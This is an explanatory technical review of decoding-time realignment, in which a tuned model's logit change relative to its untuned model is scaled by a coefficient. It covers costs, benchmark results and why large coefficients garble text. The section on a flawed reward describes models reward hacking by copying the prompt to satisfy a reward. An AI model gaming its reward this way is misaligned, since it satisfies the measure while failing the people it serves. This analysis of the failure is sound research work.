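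Plain weighting quickly becomes impractical for long responses. Chan and colleagues cite a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis that the required number of samples grows exponentially with the KL divergence of the target from the sampling distribution. This divergence is only 0.83 in the two-token example, but if it were 10, the exponential factor e^10 would be about 22,000.

Part of the trouble is that the correction arrives only after a response is complete, as *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) explains. A program can spend most of its effort finishing responses that then receive almost no weight. *Sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC) applies the correction along the way:

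1. Keep a set of partial responses, often called particles, and extend each by one token with the ordinary decoder.
2. Multiply each particle's weight by its Z_t.
3. When a few particles hold most of the weight, copy them in place of the light ones and make all weights equal again.
4. When all the particles are complete, pick one according to its weight.

Later tokens then extend the surviving partial responses. Azizi et al. and Chan et al. each prove that, among samplers that use only the text so far, the token-by-token rule keeps the weights in step 2 as stable as possible. The ordinary decoder is therefore the best starting point for the correction unless the sampler can look ahead.

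Looking ahead requires estimating F itself. Azizi and colleagues describe a method by Ji and colleagues that does this for a single model by sampling possible continuations, which takes 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as normal decoding. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) instead trains functions that steer the particles towards promising continuations. This extra training makes adjusting alignment at decoding time much less convenient.

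#### What the correction costs

Chan and colleagues timed SMC on a task of writing structured data in JSON. They combined the same model's predictions for two prompts and recorded the average seconds per response.

| Model | One set of predictions | Token-by-token mixing | SMC, 10 particles | SMC, 25 particles | SMC, 75 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 1.93 | 4.62 | 8.62 | 19.54 |
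| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.27 | 2.19 | 4.86 | 9.14 | 26.24 |

Sampling with ten particles took a little over twice as long as simple mixing. Using more particles brought the samples closer to the exact mixture, but the improvement levelled off at around 10 to 25 particles. Combining models with different vocabularies took far longer. Chan and colleagues did this byte by byte, and ten particles took between 76 and 155 seconds per response.

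Azizi and colleagues report a much smaller slowdown for a single model whose probabilities they raised to the fourth power. Decoding with 64 particles took 0.8 to 3.3 times as long as normal, because a graphics processor can extend all the particles together. Metropolis–Hastings, an older method that repeatedly rewrites parts of a response, took 10 to 43 times as long. On Qwen2.5-7B, 64 particles needed only 2.9 gigabytes more memory than a single response, since particles copied from the same parent can share stored results until they diverge. Two models would each need their own stored results for every particle.

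Some of their settings would probably help in the two-model case too. They checked the weights every 64 tokens and resampled when the *effective sample size*, a measure of how evenly the weight is spread, fell below half the number of particles. They also raised the exponent gradually over the first 100 tokens to keep a few particles from accumulating most of the weight too early. In tests with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of mathematics problems, accuracy was 76.2% with this gradual start, 74.0% without it, and 72.6% with resampling turned off. A program could raise λ from 1 to its final value in the same way.

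#### Whether it is worth it

On the same kind of mathematics problems, Azizi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B solved 49.8% with normal sampling, 62.8% with a low temperature at each token and 71.5% with SMC. Lowering the temperature at each token takes less computation than SMC and gave about 60% of SMC's improvement over normal sampling.

Chan and colleagues found a smaller gain when they mixed Phi-4's predictions for two prompts in equal parts. On a word-sorting task, accuracy was 26.2% with token-by-token mixing, the same as with the better prompt alone, and 28.5% with ten particles. Each figure has an uncertainty of more than one percentage point, so the gain could be close to zero.

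*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) uses a decoder that multiplies next-token probabilities across several chains of reasoning. Correcting this decoder mostly changed the wording of the answers and had little effect on task performance, so the paper keeps the uncorrected version, which needs less compute.

None of these experiments combines a tuned and an untuned model with a coefficient above 1, where the decoder's error is likely to be largest. Azizi and colleagues use a single model, and Chan and colleagues use only positive weights that add up to 1, which is interpolation.

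Above λ = 1, SMC could also produce broken text more often than the ordinary decoder, even though it follows the formula more closely. Z_t is large wherever the two models disagree strongly, so SMC favours partial responses that pass through those points. Some of these disagreements reflect what training taught, but others may come from tiny probabilities that the untuned model estimates badly. It makes sense for most users to start with the ordinary decoder and run SMC on a small set of prompts to check whether the approximation changes any result they care about.

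### Running costs

Without any correction, each new token requires one forward pass (one run of the network) through each model. Each model also keeps its own *key-value cache*, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so it need not reprocess the whole text. Liu and colleagues put the total at twice the time and memory of normal decoding.

A real system can be slower than that. In the table above, token-by-token mixing took six to eight times as long as running the model once, although it needed only two forward passes per token. Chan and colleagues attribute the slowdown to those two passes, but a second pass can hardly do more than double the time. The rest probably comes from the set-up, in which two GPUs ran the models and a third collected and combined their predictions at every step. Anyone planning to serve a realigned model should measure its speed directly.

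Running the two models in parallel on separate processors can bring the waiting time close to that of one model, but the total computation stays the same. Batching, which means processing several requests together, lets the requests share each read of the weights from memory. Requests in one batch can use different coefficients, because λ enters only when the program combines the logits. To compare several coefficients on the same prompt, one can process the prompt once per model and copy the caches, since the replies differ only from the first new token onwards.

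Memory use falls further if the training stage changed only a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. A single copy of the main weights can then serve as both models, with the adapter on for one pass and off for the other. Decoding still requires two passes and two caches. Liu and colleagues trained one of their models using a LoRA adapter.

Speculative decoding saves time by having the tuned model draft a few tokens alone, which the untuned model then scores in a single pass. The program uses both sets of logits to compute the realigned probabilities. It accepts each drafted token with a probability equal to the token's realigned probability divided by its tuned probability, or always if that ratio exceeds one. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement from an adjusted distribution and discards the remaining drafted tokens. The final text follows the same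 distribution as ordinary decoding with the coefficient.

This saves more when the program accepts more guesses. In the "Sure", "Sorry" and "Well" example, it would accept 85% of first tokens at λ = 0.5 and 77% at λ = 2. Suppose the tuned model guesses four tokens at a time and the untuned model can score them in the time of an ordinary pass. If the program accepts 77% of guesses, each token of the reply then takes about 1.8 passes instead of 2. At 95%, which is more realistic where the models mostly agree, each token takes about 1.35.

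Decoding takes at least one pass per token if a full-sized model guesses the tokens. A much smaller model that guesses for both can save more computation. Mitchell and colleagues report a speed-up of nearly 2.5 times in a related set-up with models of different sizes.

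## What experiments found as the coefficient was varied

Two chat models with seven and eight billion parameters showed the clearest gains from amplified alignment, improving on every reported benchmark when the coefficient rose from 1 to 2. Two smaller chat models did worse on most measures at the same setting. The best-documented tests on reasoning models used coefficients of only 1.05 and 1.1, and the gains were small enough that some may be due to chance.

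### Rewriting arguments without inventing any

In one experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the alignment strength from almost none to ten times the change made by training. The model had to turn a list of arguments for and against a proposal into natural prose without adding any arguments of its own. Search engines have a similar problem when a language model summarizes the pages they retrieve and adds claims that none of them contain.

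Liu and colleagues first trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 as the reward model. Human annotators had scored each example 1 if the rewritten text added nothing and 0 if it added something. On held-out examples, the reward model distinguished the two kinds almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.986 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). They then tuned a second PaLM 2 model against this reward for a thousand steps, with β = 0.1. They had only 91 examples for this stage and trained on 60 of them.

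They decoded at eight coefficients from 0.011 to 10 but print samples for only three, all from one prompt about student debt. The prompt includes the arguments that it is unfair to deny student borrowers the benefits of bankruptcy and that discharging their debts would only be a temporary fix for the problem of college costs.

- At λ = 0.011, which is practically the untuned model, the response adds that the debt falls hardest on low-income borrowers and that forgiving it would be costly and ineffective.
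- At λ = 2, it puts both arguments into connected sentences and invents nothing.
- At λ = 5, it copies both arguments word for word, with no connecting prose and with stray fragments such as "301" and "text20" between them.

The sample at λ = 2 is clearly the best of the three. But there is no sample at λ = 1, so we can't tell whether amplifying the alignment improved on the ordinary tuned model.

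The evidence is also purely qualitative. Liu and colleagues describe a language model rater that judges whether a paragraph contains additional points, but they give no scores for the different coefficients. Such scores would not have shown the main failure at λ = 5, word-for-word copying, because a copy contains no additional points.

The reward has the same blind spot, and Liu and colleagues describe the copying as reward hacking. However, a reward of exactly 0 or 1 would not produce the copying under the ideal formula, which keeps acceptable responses in their original proportions, so copies would remain as rare among them as in the untuned model. The reward model may have scored copies slightly higher than good prose, and a large coefficient would magnify that difference. Training on 60 prompts may also have taught the model to copy for reasons that have little to do with the reward.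 The published samples aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Chat models at twice the training change

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) report results for four chat models in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*. They fine-tuned pretrained Llama and Qwen models on conversations to get SFT models, then applied DPO using the UltraFeedback preference dataset. As a baseline for their own method, they also decoded from each SFT and DPO pair at λ = 2.

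The experiments used three benchmarks, all scored by a language model judge. For AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, the judge compares each response with a fixed reference response, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins. AlpacaEval 2 also has a length-controlled score, which estimates what that percentage would be if the two responses were equally long. MT-Bench consists of two-turn conversations, and the judge grades each turn from 1 to 10.

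| Model | λ | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 (SFT) | 3.06 | 2.79 | 3.6 | 6.99 | 6.43 |
| | 1 (DPO) | 20.16 | 15.02 | 26.2 | 7.66 | 7.28 |
| | 2 | 28.63 | 25.68 | 36.3 | 7.74 | 7.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 (SFT) | 5.42 | 3.59 | 8.3 | 7.43 | 7.01 |
| | 1 (DPO) | 25.20 | 20.92 | 45.5 | 8.21 | 7.80 |
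| | 2 | 36.53 | 34.73 | 58.0 | 8.59 | 8.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 (SFT) | 2.83 | 2.42 | 2.0 | 6.39 | 5.53 |
| | 1 (DPO) | 11.44 | 10.47 | 11.6 | 6.98 | 6.51 |
| | 2 | 4.50 | 4.97 | 19.8 | 6.30 | 5.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 (SFT) | 2.55 | 2.54 | 2.8 | 6.85 | 5.30 |
| | 1 (DPO) | 8.38 | 8.36 | 15.6 | 7.49 | 6.68 |
| | 2 | 4.50 | 4.97 | 9.9 | 7.09 | 6.59 |

For the two larger models, raising λ from 1 to 2 added 8 to 11 points to the length-controlled score and 10 to 13 points on Arena-Hard. These gains are unlikely to be noise, since both benchmarks use several hundred prompts. They were a third to nearly three-fifths of what the same models gained between 0 and 1, so the second increase helped less than the first. Zhu and colleagues tried only one coefficient above 1 on these pairs, so it is unknown where further increases would start to lower the scores.

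Qwen2.5-1.5B got worse on all five measures. Llama-3.2-3B is harder to judge, because its Arena-Hard score rose by 8 points while its AlpacaEval scores fell by more than half and its MT-Bench grades dropped below those of the SFT model.

Both small models also score 4.50 and 4.97 on AlpacaEval's two measures at λ = 2. Two different models are unlikely to match to the second decimal on both measures, so one pair of numbers is probably a copying error. The Llama pair is more suspicious because it contradicts the Arena-Hard result. Zhu and colleagues' own method, which builds the adjustment into a single model, also gave Llama-3.2-3B a length-controlled score of 12.01 and an Arena-Hard score of 21.8 at λ = 2. But the low MT-Bench grades are consistent with a real decline. The 1.5B model did get worse even if its AlpacaEval scores are wrong, but the effect of λ = 2 on the 3B model remains unclear.

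#### Doubling λ did not match halving β

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with several DPO settings. Their baseline's scores match those of the run with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. According to the theory, λ = 2 should then approximate training at β = 0.005, and they trained a model with that β and the same learning rate.

| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
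|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at β = 0.01 | 25.20 | 20.92 | 45.5 |
| Trained at β = 0.005 | 26.94 | 22.30 | 46.7 |
| Realigned from β = 0.01 with λ = 2 | 36.53 | 34.73 | 58.0 |

Halving β raised the length-controlled score by less than 2 points, whereas doubling λ raised it by 11. Both models were trained for a single pass over the data at a low learning rate, so they probably stopped well short of the best distribution for their β. If so, the learning rate and the number of steps limited how far the models moved, and β made little difference.

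Raising the learning rate tenfold didn't help either. Arena-Hard scores fell to 31.0 at β = 0.01 and 9.7 at β = 0.005. Decoding at λ = 2 therefore scored higher than any of these four full training runs, but its score greatly overestimated what retraining at half the β would achieve.

### What a judge's score can hide

#### Length and style

Judges often prefer longer answers. At λ = 2, the raw AlpacaEval score rose more than the length-controlled score (10.7 points versus 8.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, and 13.8 versus 11.3 for Qwen2.5-7B). This suggests the replies grew longer and that length accounts for part of the raw gain. The Arena-Hard scores are raw win rates, so length may have inflated them too.

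Correcting for length doesn't remove a preference for style, such as a confident tone or neat formatting. The preferences in UltraFeedback come from AI models, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, is also an AI model. If AI raters prefer a style that people don't, DPO would train the model toward that style, and a larger coefficient would strengthen it. The judge would then give higher scores to text that is no more useful to people.

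The judge is also a Qwen model, as are two of the tested models. This could distort a comparison between Qwen and Llama, but it matters less when comparing one model at two coefficients, and Llama-3.1-8B improved as well. Scores from this judge are not comparable with published scores from other judges.

#### Later turns and other skills

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard test only single replies, and UltraFeedback contains only single-turn conversations. A model can therefore get better at answering a first question but worse at following a conversation, and these two benchmarks would not detect the decline. Second-turn grades rose at λ = 2 for the two larger models, so ordinary decoding with a coefficient did not cause this problem in those models.

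It did appear in Zhu and colleagues' single-model version of Qwen2.5-7B. As λ rose from 0.5 to 2, its Arena-Hard score rose from 30.5 to 50.3, but its second-turn grade fell from 7.53 to 5.58. In one of their examples, a model solves a puzzle about five parked cars. When the user then asks it to list the car colours from last to first, it ignores the puzzle and lists popular car colours in general.

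The same version became less accurate at mathematics, falling from 82.2% at λ = 0 to 65.5% at λ = 2 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, rose from 56.4 to 61.1. When choosing a coefficient by a judge's score, it also helps to run tests with checkable answers and some conversations of several turns.

#### How the text was generated

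Zhu and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Sampling occasionally draws a very unlikely token, which is one cause of garbled text, so their results at λ = 2 may be better than a user would get when sampling at a temperature of 0.7 or 1.

### Reasoning models

Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer. Experiments on these models avoid the problems of using a judge, but many of the training recipes have no KL penalty, so there is no β for λ to rescale.

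#### Scaling the change between two checkpoints

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, measured how the log-probability of each token in a fixed set of worked solutions changed during training. In one RLVR run on a 1.5B model, a straight line accounted for about 83% of the variation for the median token. The figure was only 34% in an SFT run, although that run used a different model and dataset. The RLVR result makes extrapolation more plausible, because if log-probabilities keep moving along straight lines, multiplying the change so far gives an estimate of what further training would do.

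One experiment applied the scaling rule to the logits of two checkpoints from the same training run of DeepScaleR, a 1.5B model trained on mathematics. The earlier checkpoint replaces the untuned model, so the coefficient is comparable with λ only if that checkpoint was saved before training started.

| Benchmark | Standard training | Extrapolated logits |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 41.9% | 44.6% |
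| AIME 2025 | 31.4% | 33.3% |
| MATH-500 | 88.0% | 89.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 17.9% | 19.8% |

The average gain is 1.9 percentage points. Wang and colleagues report it as 4.2%, which is relative to the starting score. They suggest that extrapolation avoids the instability of late training.

The gain in programming is less impressive than it looks, because extrapolation seems to have recovered only a small part of an ability that the model had earlier in training and then largely lost. Elsewhere in the paper, the model scores 27.1% on LiveCodeBench after only 200 steps of standard training.

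When the weights were extrapolated instead of the logits, using checkpoints from steps 0 and 300, accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at a coefficient of about 3 and then declined. Both checkpoints came from early in a long training run, which may be why such a large coefficient still helped.

#### Extrapolating only at selected tokens

RLVR changes relatively few of a model's token choices. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a decoder used the untuned model's tokens but switched to the RL-trained model's wherever their top choices differed, which happened for only about 4% of tokens. Amplifying the difference everywhere could therefore do more harm than good, since most of the text needs no correction.

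Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, accordingly apply the coefficient only at some tokens. Their main procedure works as follows:

1. The base model draws a token.
2. The program computes the token's log-ratio between the RL-trained model and the base model.
3. If the log-ratio is below a threshold such as −0.3, meaning that training cut the token's probability by at least a quarter, the program discards the token and draws a new one from the extrapolated distribution.

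They write the strength as γ = λ − 1. For each of three RL-trained models, they combined coefficients of 1.05 and 1.1 with five thresholds. Between 5% and 17% of the tokens came from the extrapolated distribution. As a control, they ran the same procedure with replacements drawn from the ordinary RL-trained model, which corresponds to λ = 1. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024, averaged over the settings where stated.

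| Model | RL-trained model alone | Replacement at λ = 1, average | Replacement at λ = 1.05 or 1.1, average | Best single setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-32B | 52.60 | 51.98 | 53.88 | 55.42 |
| ORZ-32B | 46.15 | 44.17 | 45.75 | 47.50 |
| UniReason-14B | 54.58 | 53.54 | 54.29 | 55.83 |

Huang, Meng and colleagues emphasize the best settings, which beat the RL-trained models by 1 to 3 points, but they chose those settings using the same problems on which they report results. Averaged over all ten settings, extrapolation beat the RL-trained model only for DAPO-32B and scored slightly lower for the other two. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so even with 32 responses to each, a difference of about a point can easily be due to chance.

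The comparison with λ = 1 is more convincing because only the coefficient changes. Extrapolation did better in 26 of the 30 settings, by an average of 0.7 to 1.9 points depending on the model. On 272 undergraduate science problems, it did better in ten of twelve settings. In the other two, ORZ-32B at λ = 1.1 scored about a point lower than with plain replacement.

Another experiment started from the RL-trained model instead of the base model, which is closer to ordinary decoding with a coefficient. DAPO-32B scored 52.5% without any intervention. At λ = 1.1, it scored 54.0% when 1.8% of the tokens came from the extrapolated distribution, 55.3% at 5.2% and 55.1% at 20%. Drawing about 5% of the tokens from that distribution was therefore enough to get the whole gain, though this test covers only one model.

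### Which coefficients the evidence supports

Coefficients up to 2 are reasonable to try on a DPO-tuned chat model with about seven or eight billion weights, but whether anything above 1 helps depends on how far the original training went. Liu and colleagues found that λ = 1 already gave Zephyr-7B nearly its best MT-Bench score, so doubling the difference is not a safe default even at this size. There is little support for using coefficients of 5 and above for general text, since PaLM 2 produced stray fragments at 5 and Zephyr did at 10.

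For chat models with three billion weights or fewer, a coefficient of 1 is safer unless a test on the intended task shows a benefit from another value. The data cover only two such models, and the numbers for one are doubtful, so size may not be the reason.

For reasoning models trained with RLVR, the evidence supports coefficients of 1.05 to 1.1 at selected tokens, and the expected gain is a point or two at most. Larger coefficients may work, but long answers leave more room for error. If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of being a damaging mistake, about 5% of 500-token replies contain one, compared with 63% of 10,000-token solutions.

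Coefficients between 0 and 1 rarely damage the text, but the behaviour may change abruptly. Zhu and colleagues trained an added layer on short solutions to make the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answer more quickly, and used λ to scale the layer's effect on the logits. As λ rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the average length of the model's answers on AIME 2024 dropped from 8,718 tokens to 712, and accuracy fell from 42.9% to 11.3%. A setting halfway between two models can therefore behave almost entirely like one of them, and a sweep in steps of 0.25 can miss the point where the behaviour changes.

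Negative coefficients have the least evidence. In the same experiment, λ = −0.25 pushed the model away from short answers and raised its accuracy from 51.7% to 55.0% on AIME 2024 and from 36.7% to 44.2% on AIME 2025. With eight responses to each of 30 problems, the AIME 2024 gain could be chance. A negative coefficient is useful only when one wants less of what the training added, which here was a tendency toward short answers.

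## Why large coefficients break the text, and how to limit them

A large coefficient can break text in four ways. It can promote nonsense tokens, remove the variety that keeps text from repeating, lead both models into text unlike their training data, or over-optimize a flawed reward. These problems need different remedies. For example, a filter against nonsense tokens won't stop the model from copying the prompt if the reward favours copying.

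### Nonsense tokens with large log-ratios

Extrapolation favors tokens whose probability rose during training, even if they are still very unlikely. Suppose the earlier choice between "Sure", "Sorry" and "Well" includes a fourth token, a stray fragment of web code. The untuned model gives it a probability of 0.000001 and the tuned model 0.0001. Training raised its probability a hundredfold but only doubled that of "Sorry", so each unit of λ multiplies its odds relative to "Sorry" by 50.

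| λ | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "Well" | Stray token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tuned) | 30% | 60% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 10.3% | 82.2% | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 67.1% | 2.8% | 28.0% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 4.6% | 0.1% | 95.3% |
| 5 | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 99.9% |

Training does little to prevent such a rise. Raising the stray token's probability from 0.000001 to 0.0001 lowers the log-probability of the correct token by only about 0.0001. It also adds less than 0.0005 to the KL divergence at that position, so with a β of 0.1 the penalty is less than 0.00005. The changes in these tiny probabilities are therefore mostly side effects of weight changes made for other reasons.

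The errors don't cancel out either. Suppose two tokens are equally unlikely in the untuned model, and tuning happens to multiply one probability by ten and divide the other by ten. At λ = 3, the first is multiplied by 1,000 and the second divided by 1,000, so their combined weight before rescaling is about 500 times what it was in the untuned model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are many chances for this to happen at every step.

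Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Contrastive Decoding*, where they subtracted a small model's log-probabilities from a large model's. In a passage that should have continued with "1961", the token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 in a billion under the large model but less than 1 in 10 trillion under the small one, which gave it the highest log-ratio of any token, about 10.6. *PromptCD* (2026) warns of the same effect when a decoder subtracts one model's predictions under two different prompts. A tuned and an untuned model of the same size probably differ less than a large and a small model do, but a large coefficient can amplify the smaller difference enough to cause the same problem.

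Ordinary truncation doesn't solve this, because it ranks tokens by their combined scores. At λ = 3, a top-p of 0.95 keeps "Sorry" and the stray token and discards "Sure" and "Well". This may be why Zephyr produced garbled text at λ = 10 even with a top-k of 50.

### Too little variety

Without the stray token, a large coefficient puts nearly all the probability on one word. The entropy of the three-token distribution, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, falls from 0.90 at λ = 1 to 0.58 at λ = 2 and 0.07 at λ = 5. These values are equivalent to about 2.5, 1.8 and 1.1 equally likely options.

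Sampling from such a distribution is almost the same as greedy decoding, which, as Li and colleagues point out, tends to produce repetitive text in open-ended writing. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a model is more likely to repeat it, and often the loop ends only when sampling happens to pick a different token. If the chance of that is 10% at each repetition, the loop has a 12% chance of continuing for another 20 repetitions. If extrapolation cuts the 10% to 0.1%, the chance of continuing that long rises to 98%.

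Low entropy is a fault when a user asks for ten story ideas, but not when a question has one correct answer and should get nearly the same reply every time.

### Text that neither model knows how to continue

Both models learned to continue mostly coherent text. If the decoder writes "text20" in the middle of a sentence, both must continue a passage that hardly resembles their training data. Their predictions become less reliable, and so does the difference between them. The coefficient amplifies the extra noise, which makes another stray token more likely. Coherent text can also be unlike the training data, for instance when it contains a refusal more extreme than any either model saw.

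Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, found signs of such a cascade in a related setting, where an aligned model suggests tokens whenever an unaligned one is uncertain. They tested combinations of nine models on six benchmarks. Combinations that needed more suggestions tended to score worse, and the correlation was statistically significant on three benchmarks. Scores were generally worse when more than about 20% of the tokens were suggested. They attribute this to bad suggestions making the following text harder to continue, which triggers more suggestions. Difficult questions could also produce this pattern, since they cause both more uncertainty and more wrong answers.

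One can check whether errors are compounding in a realigned model by running the tuned and untuned models over a reply that the tuned model wrote, and calculating the realigned probabilities at each position without sampling from them. If nonsense tokens get little probability there but a lot in the realigned model's own replies, earlier mistakes are causing later ones.

### A flawed reward

The text can get worse even when the decoder samples exactly from the distribution that the theory describes. Liu and colleagues demonstrated the risk by training T5-small, a small summarization model, with a deliberately crude reward of 0 for summaries between 40 and 50 tokens long and −1 for all others. As λ increased, more summaries had the right length, but their overall quality fell. A model could earn the full reward by copying the source text and stopping after 40 to 50 tokens.

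Copied text is fluent, and each of its tokens can be likely under both models, so a filter for unlikely tokens will not catch it. The flaws in real preference training are less obvious, but the coefficient amplifies them too.

### How to find the cause

The most direct test is to train a model at β/λ and give it the same prompts. If the retrained model fails in the same way, the objective is the cause, and changing the decoder will not help. If only the realigned model fails, the cause is either the token-by-token approximation or the unreliable probabilities of unlikely tokens, including any errors that follow from them.

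This test works only if retraining noticeably changed the model. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, halving β barely changed the scores, so fluent text from such a model would be weak evidence about the objective. The test is inconclusive if the retrained model's KL divergence from the untuned model is much smaller than the realigned model's. A retrained model can also fail because its training run went wrong.

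Another test, which needs no training, is to sample a few hundred replies from the tuned model, calculate the log-ratio of each whole reply, and read those with the highest values. These are the replies that a larger coefficient should favour. If they are copies of the prompt or strings of stock phrases, the implicit reward is flawed. The decoder can't be the cause, because the test doesn't use extrapolated decoding. The test covers only replies that the tuned model already produces, so it can miss problems that appear at much larger coefficients.

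Decoding again with a plausibility mask, which removes tokens to which the tuned model assigns low probability, helps separate the remaining causes. If this fixes the text, those tokens were the problem. If it doesn't, the next test is to run sequential Monte Carlo with the same mask on a few prompts, calculating each Z_t over the remaining tokens only. An improvement suggests that the token-by-token approximation was the problem. Anyone using compressed models should also repeat the run at full precision.

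Some measurements can reveal these problems before anyone reads the replies:

| What to log | How to calculate it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Average over all steps, before truncation | A fall means less variety, while a sudden rise can mean noisy predictions |
| Repetition | Divide distinct by total word sequences, for lengths of two, three and four, and multiply the results | Values near 1 mean almost no repetition, and values near 0 mean a lot |
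| Copying | Share of the reply's eight-word sequences that also occur in the prompt | A rise suggests that the reward favours copying |
| KL from the untuned and tuned models | Calculate both at every step and add them up over the reply | A jump in the distance from the tuned model suggests stray tokens |
| Tokens unlikely under both models | Share of written tokens with a probability below 0.001 in each | A rise suggests stray tokens or unfamiliar text |

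Li and colleagues used the same repetition measure. The other cut-offs are only starting points. Every value needs to be compared with the tuned model's value on the same prompts, because ordinary sampling also produces some repetition and unlikely tokens.

In the example at λ = 5, entropy is close to zero whether the probability concentrates on "Sorry" or on the stray token, so entropy alone does not distinguish the two cases. The KL divergence from the tuned model does, at 0.46 without the stray token and 9.2 with it.

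### Plausibility masks

Li and colleagues excluded tokens like "NetMessage" by keeping only tokens whose probability under the large model was at least a tenth of the top token's. For a realigned model with λ above 1, the tuned model takes the large model's place. In the example, the tuned model's top token has a probability of 0.6, so the threshold is 0.06, which keeps "Sure", "Sorry" and "Well" and removes the stray token.

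The mask also helps when the next token is easy to predict. After "unic", the rest of "unicorn" has a probability near 0.99 under both models, so its log-ratio is almost zero and a bad continuation could score higher. In such cases, the mask often leaves only the correct token.

In the decoding loop, the mask replaces the line that combines the logits:

```
lt = log_softmax(t)                  # tuned log-probabilities
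lu = log_softmax(u)                  # untuned log-probabilities
z  = lt + (λ - 1) * (lt - lu)        # same result as before
z[lt < max(lt) + log(0.1)] = -infinity
```

With a negative coefficient, the threshold should come from the untuned model instead, because the tuned model may have suppressed the tokens the user wants to restore.

Masking does not prevent the loss of variety. At λ = 5, "Sorry" still has about 99% of the probability. Raising the temperature to 2 after masking lowers that to 87%, but also weakens the effect of the coefficient.

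The mask is also weaker where the tuned model spreads probability over many tokens. If the top token has a probability of only 0.02, a token at 0.002 survives. If training raised that second token's probability a hundredfold and left the top token's unchanged, the second token becomes 1,000 times as likely as the top token at λ = 3.

#### Tests with amplified differences

In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) tested the mask at coefficients up to 11. They used models that earlier researchers had trained on documents containing invented facts, and amplified the effect of that training so that the facts would appear in the generated text. One language model summarized 50 generated texts, and another graded the summary from 1 to 5 by how many of the facts it contained. The table gives average grades with no mask and with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 times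 the top probability.

| λ | Gemma-3-1B, no mask | Gemma-3-1B, 0.1 | Qwen3-32B, no mask | Qwen3-32B, 0.1 | Qwen3-32B, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.84 | 3.71 | 3.13 | 1.82 | 1.62 |
| 1.5 | 4.13 | 4.18 | 3.64 | 3.49 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 3.60 | 4.31 | 3.96 | 3.49 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.02 | 4.44 | 4.36 | 4.11 | 1.44 |
| 6 | 2.84 | 4.31 | 3.82 | 3.53 | 1.87 |
| 11 | 2.78 | 4.49 | 3.27 | 3.62 | 1.24 |

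For the small model, the mask almost eliminated the steady decline. The large model did best without a mask at λ = 3, and the strict threshold of 0.5 ruined its results. Brzozowski and colleagues suggest that the strict mask removed the tokens carrying the new facts before the coefficient could promote them. A strict mask could also remove the tokens that carry a rare but important effect of alignment training, so a threshold between 0.05 and 0.1 is a more sensible start than 0.5. The grades measure recovered facts, which a garbled text can still contain, so they don't show that chat replies at λ = 11 would be readable.

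#### The mask needs its own control

At λ = 1, the mask alone raised Gemma's grade from 2.84 to 3.71, so researchers who add a mask and a coefficient together can mistake the mask's gain for an effect of the coefficient. The same problem has come up in research on models that describe images, where contrastive decoding subtracts the model's predictions for a distorted image or prompt to stop it from mentioning objects that aren't in the picture. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argues that the mask makes sampling close to greedy decoding, and that this alone improves the scores.

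*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on three such methods. Greedy decoding accounted for most of the reported improvement in captions. Replacing the subtracted difference with random noise of similar size, while keeping the mask, left the scores unchanged or improved them.

A distorted image is very different from an untuned model, so these results don't imply that scaling a training change is useless. But they do mean that any test of λ = 2 with a mask should include a control with λ = 1 and the same mask and temperature.

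### Limiting individual log-ratios

A gentler option keeps every token but limits how much the coefficient can raise its probability. Mitchell and colleagues tried this in emulated fine-tuning, which adjusts a small tuned model's output by the ratio of a large base model's token probabilities to a small base model's. They applied the ratio only to tokens in the small tuned model's top-p set and left the other tokens with the weight that model gave them.

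| Top-p used for the filter | Factual errors per prompt | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.300 | 66.8 |
| 0.95 | 0.289 | 67.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.352 | 67.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.348 | 67.0 |

Mitchell and colleagues describe the filter as a mild improvement, but errors fell only at 0.95 and rose at both stricter settings. If they used 256 prompts, as in their main experiments, each error figure is uncertain by about 0.03, so the fall of 0.011 could easily be chance. The test also kept the difference at full strength, so it doesn't show how much the filter would help at λ = 3, where unlikely tokens cause far more trouble.

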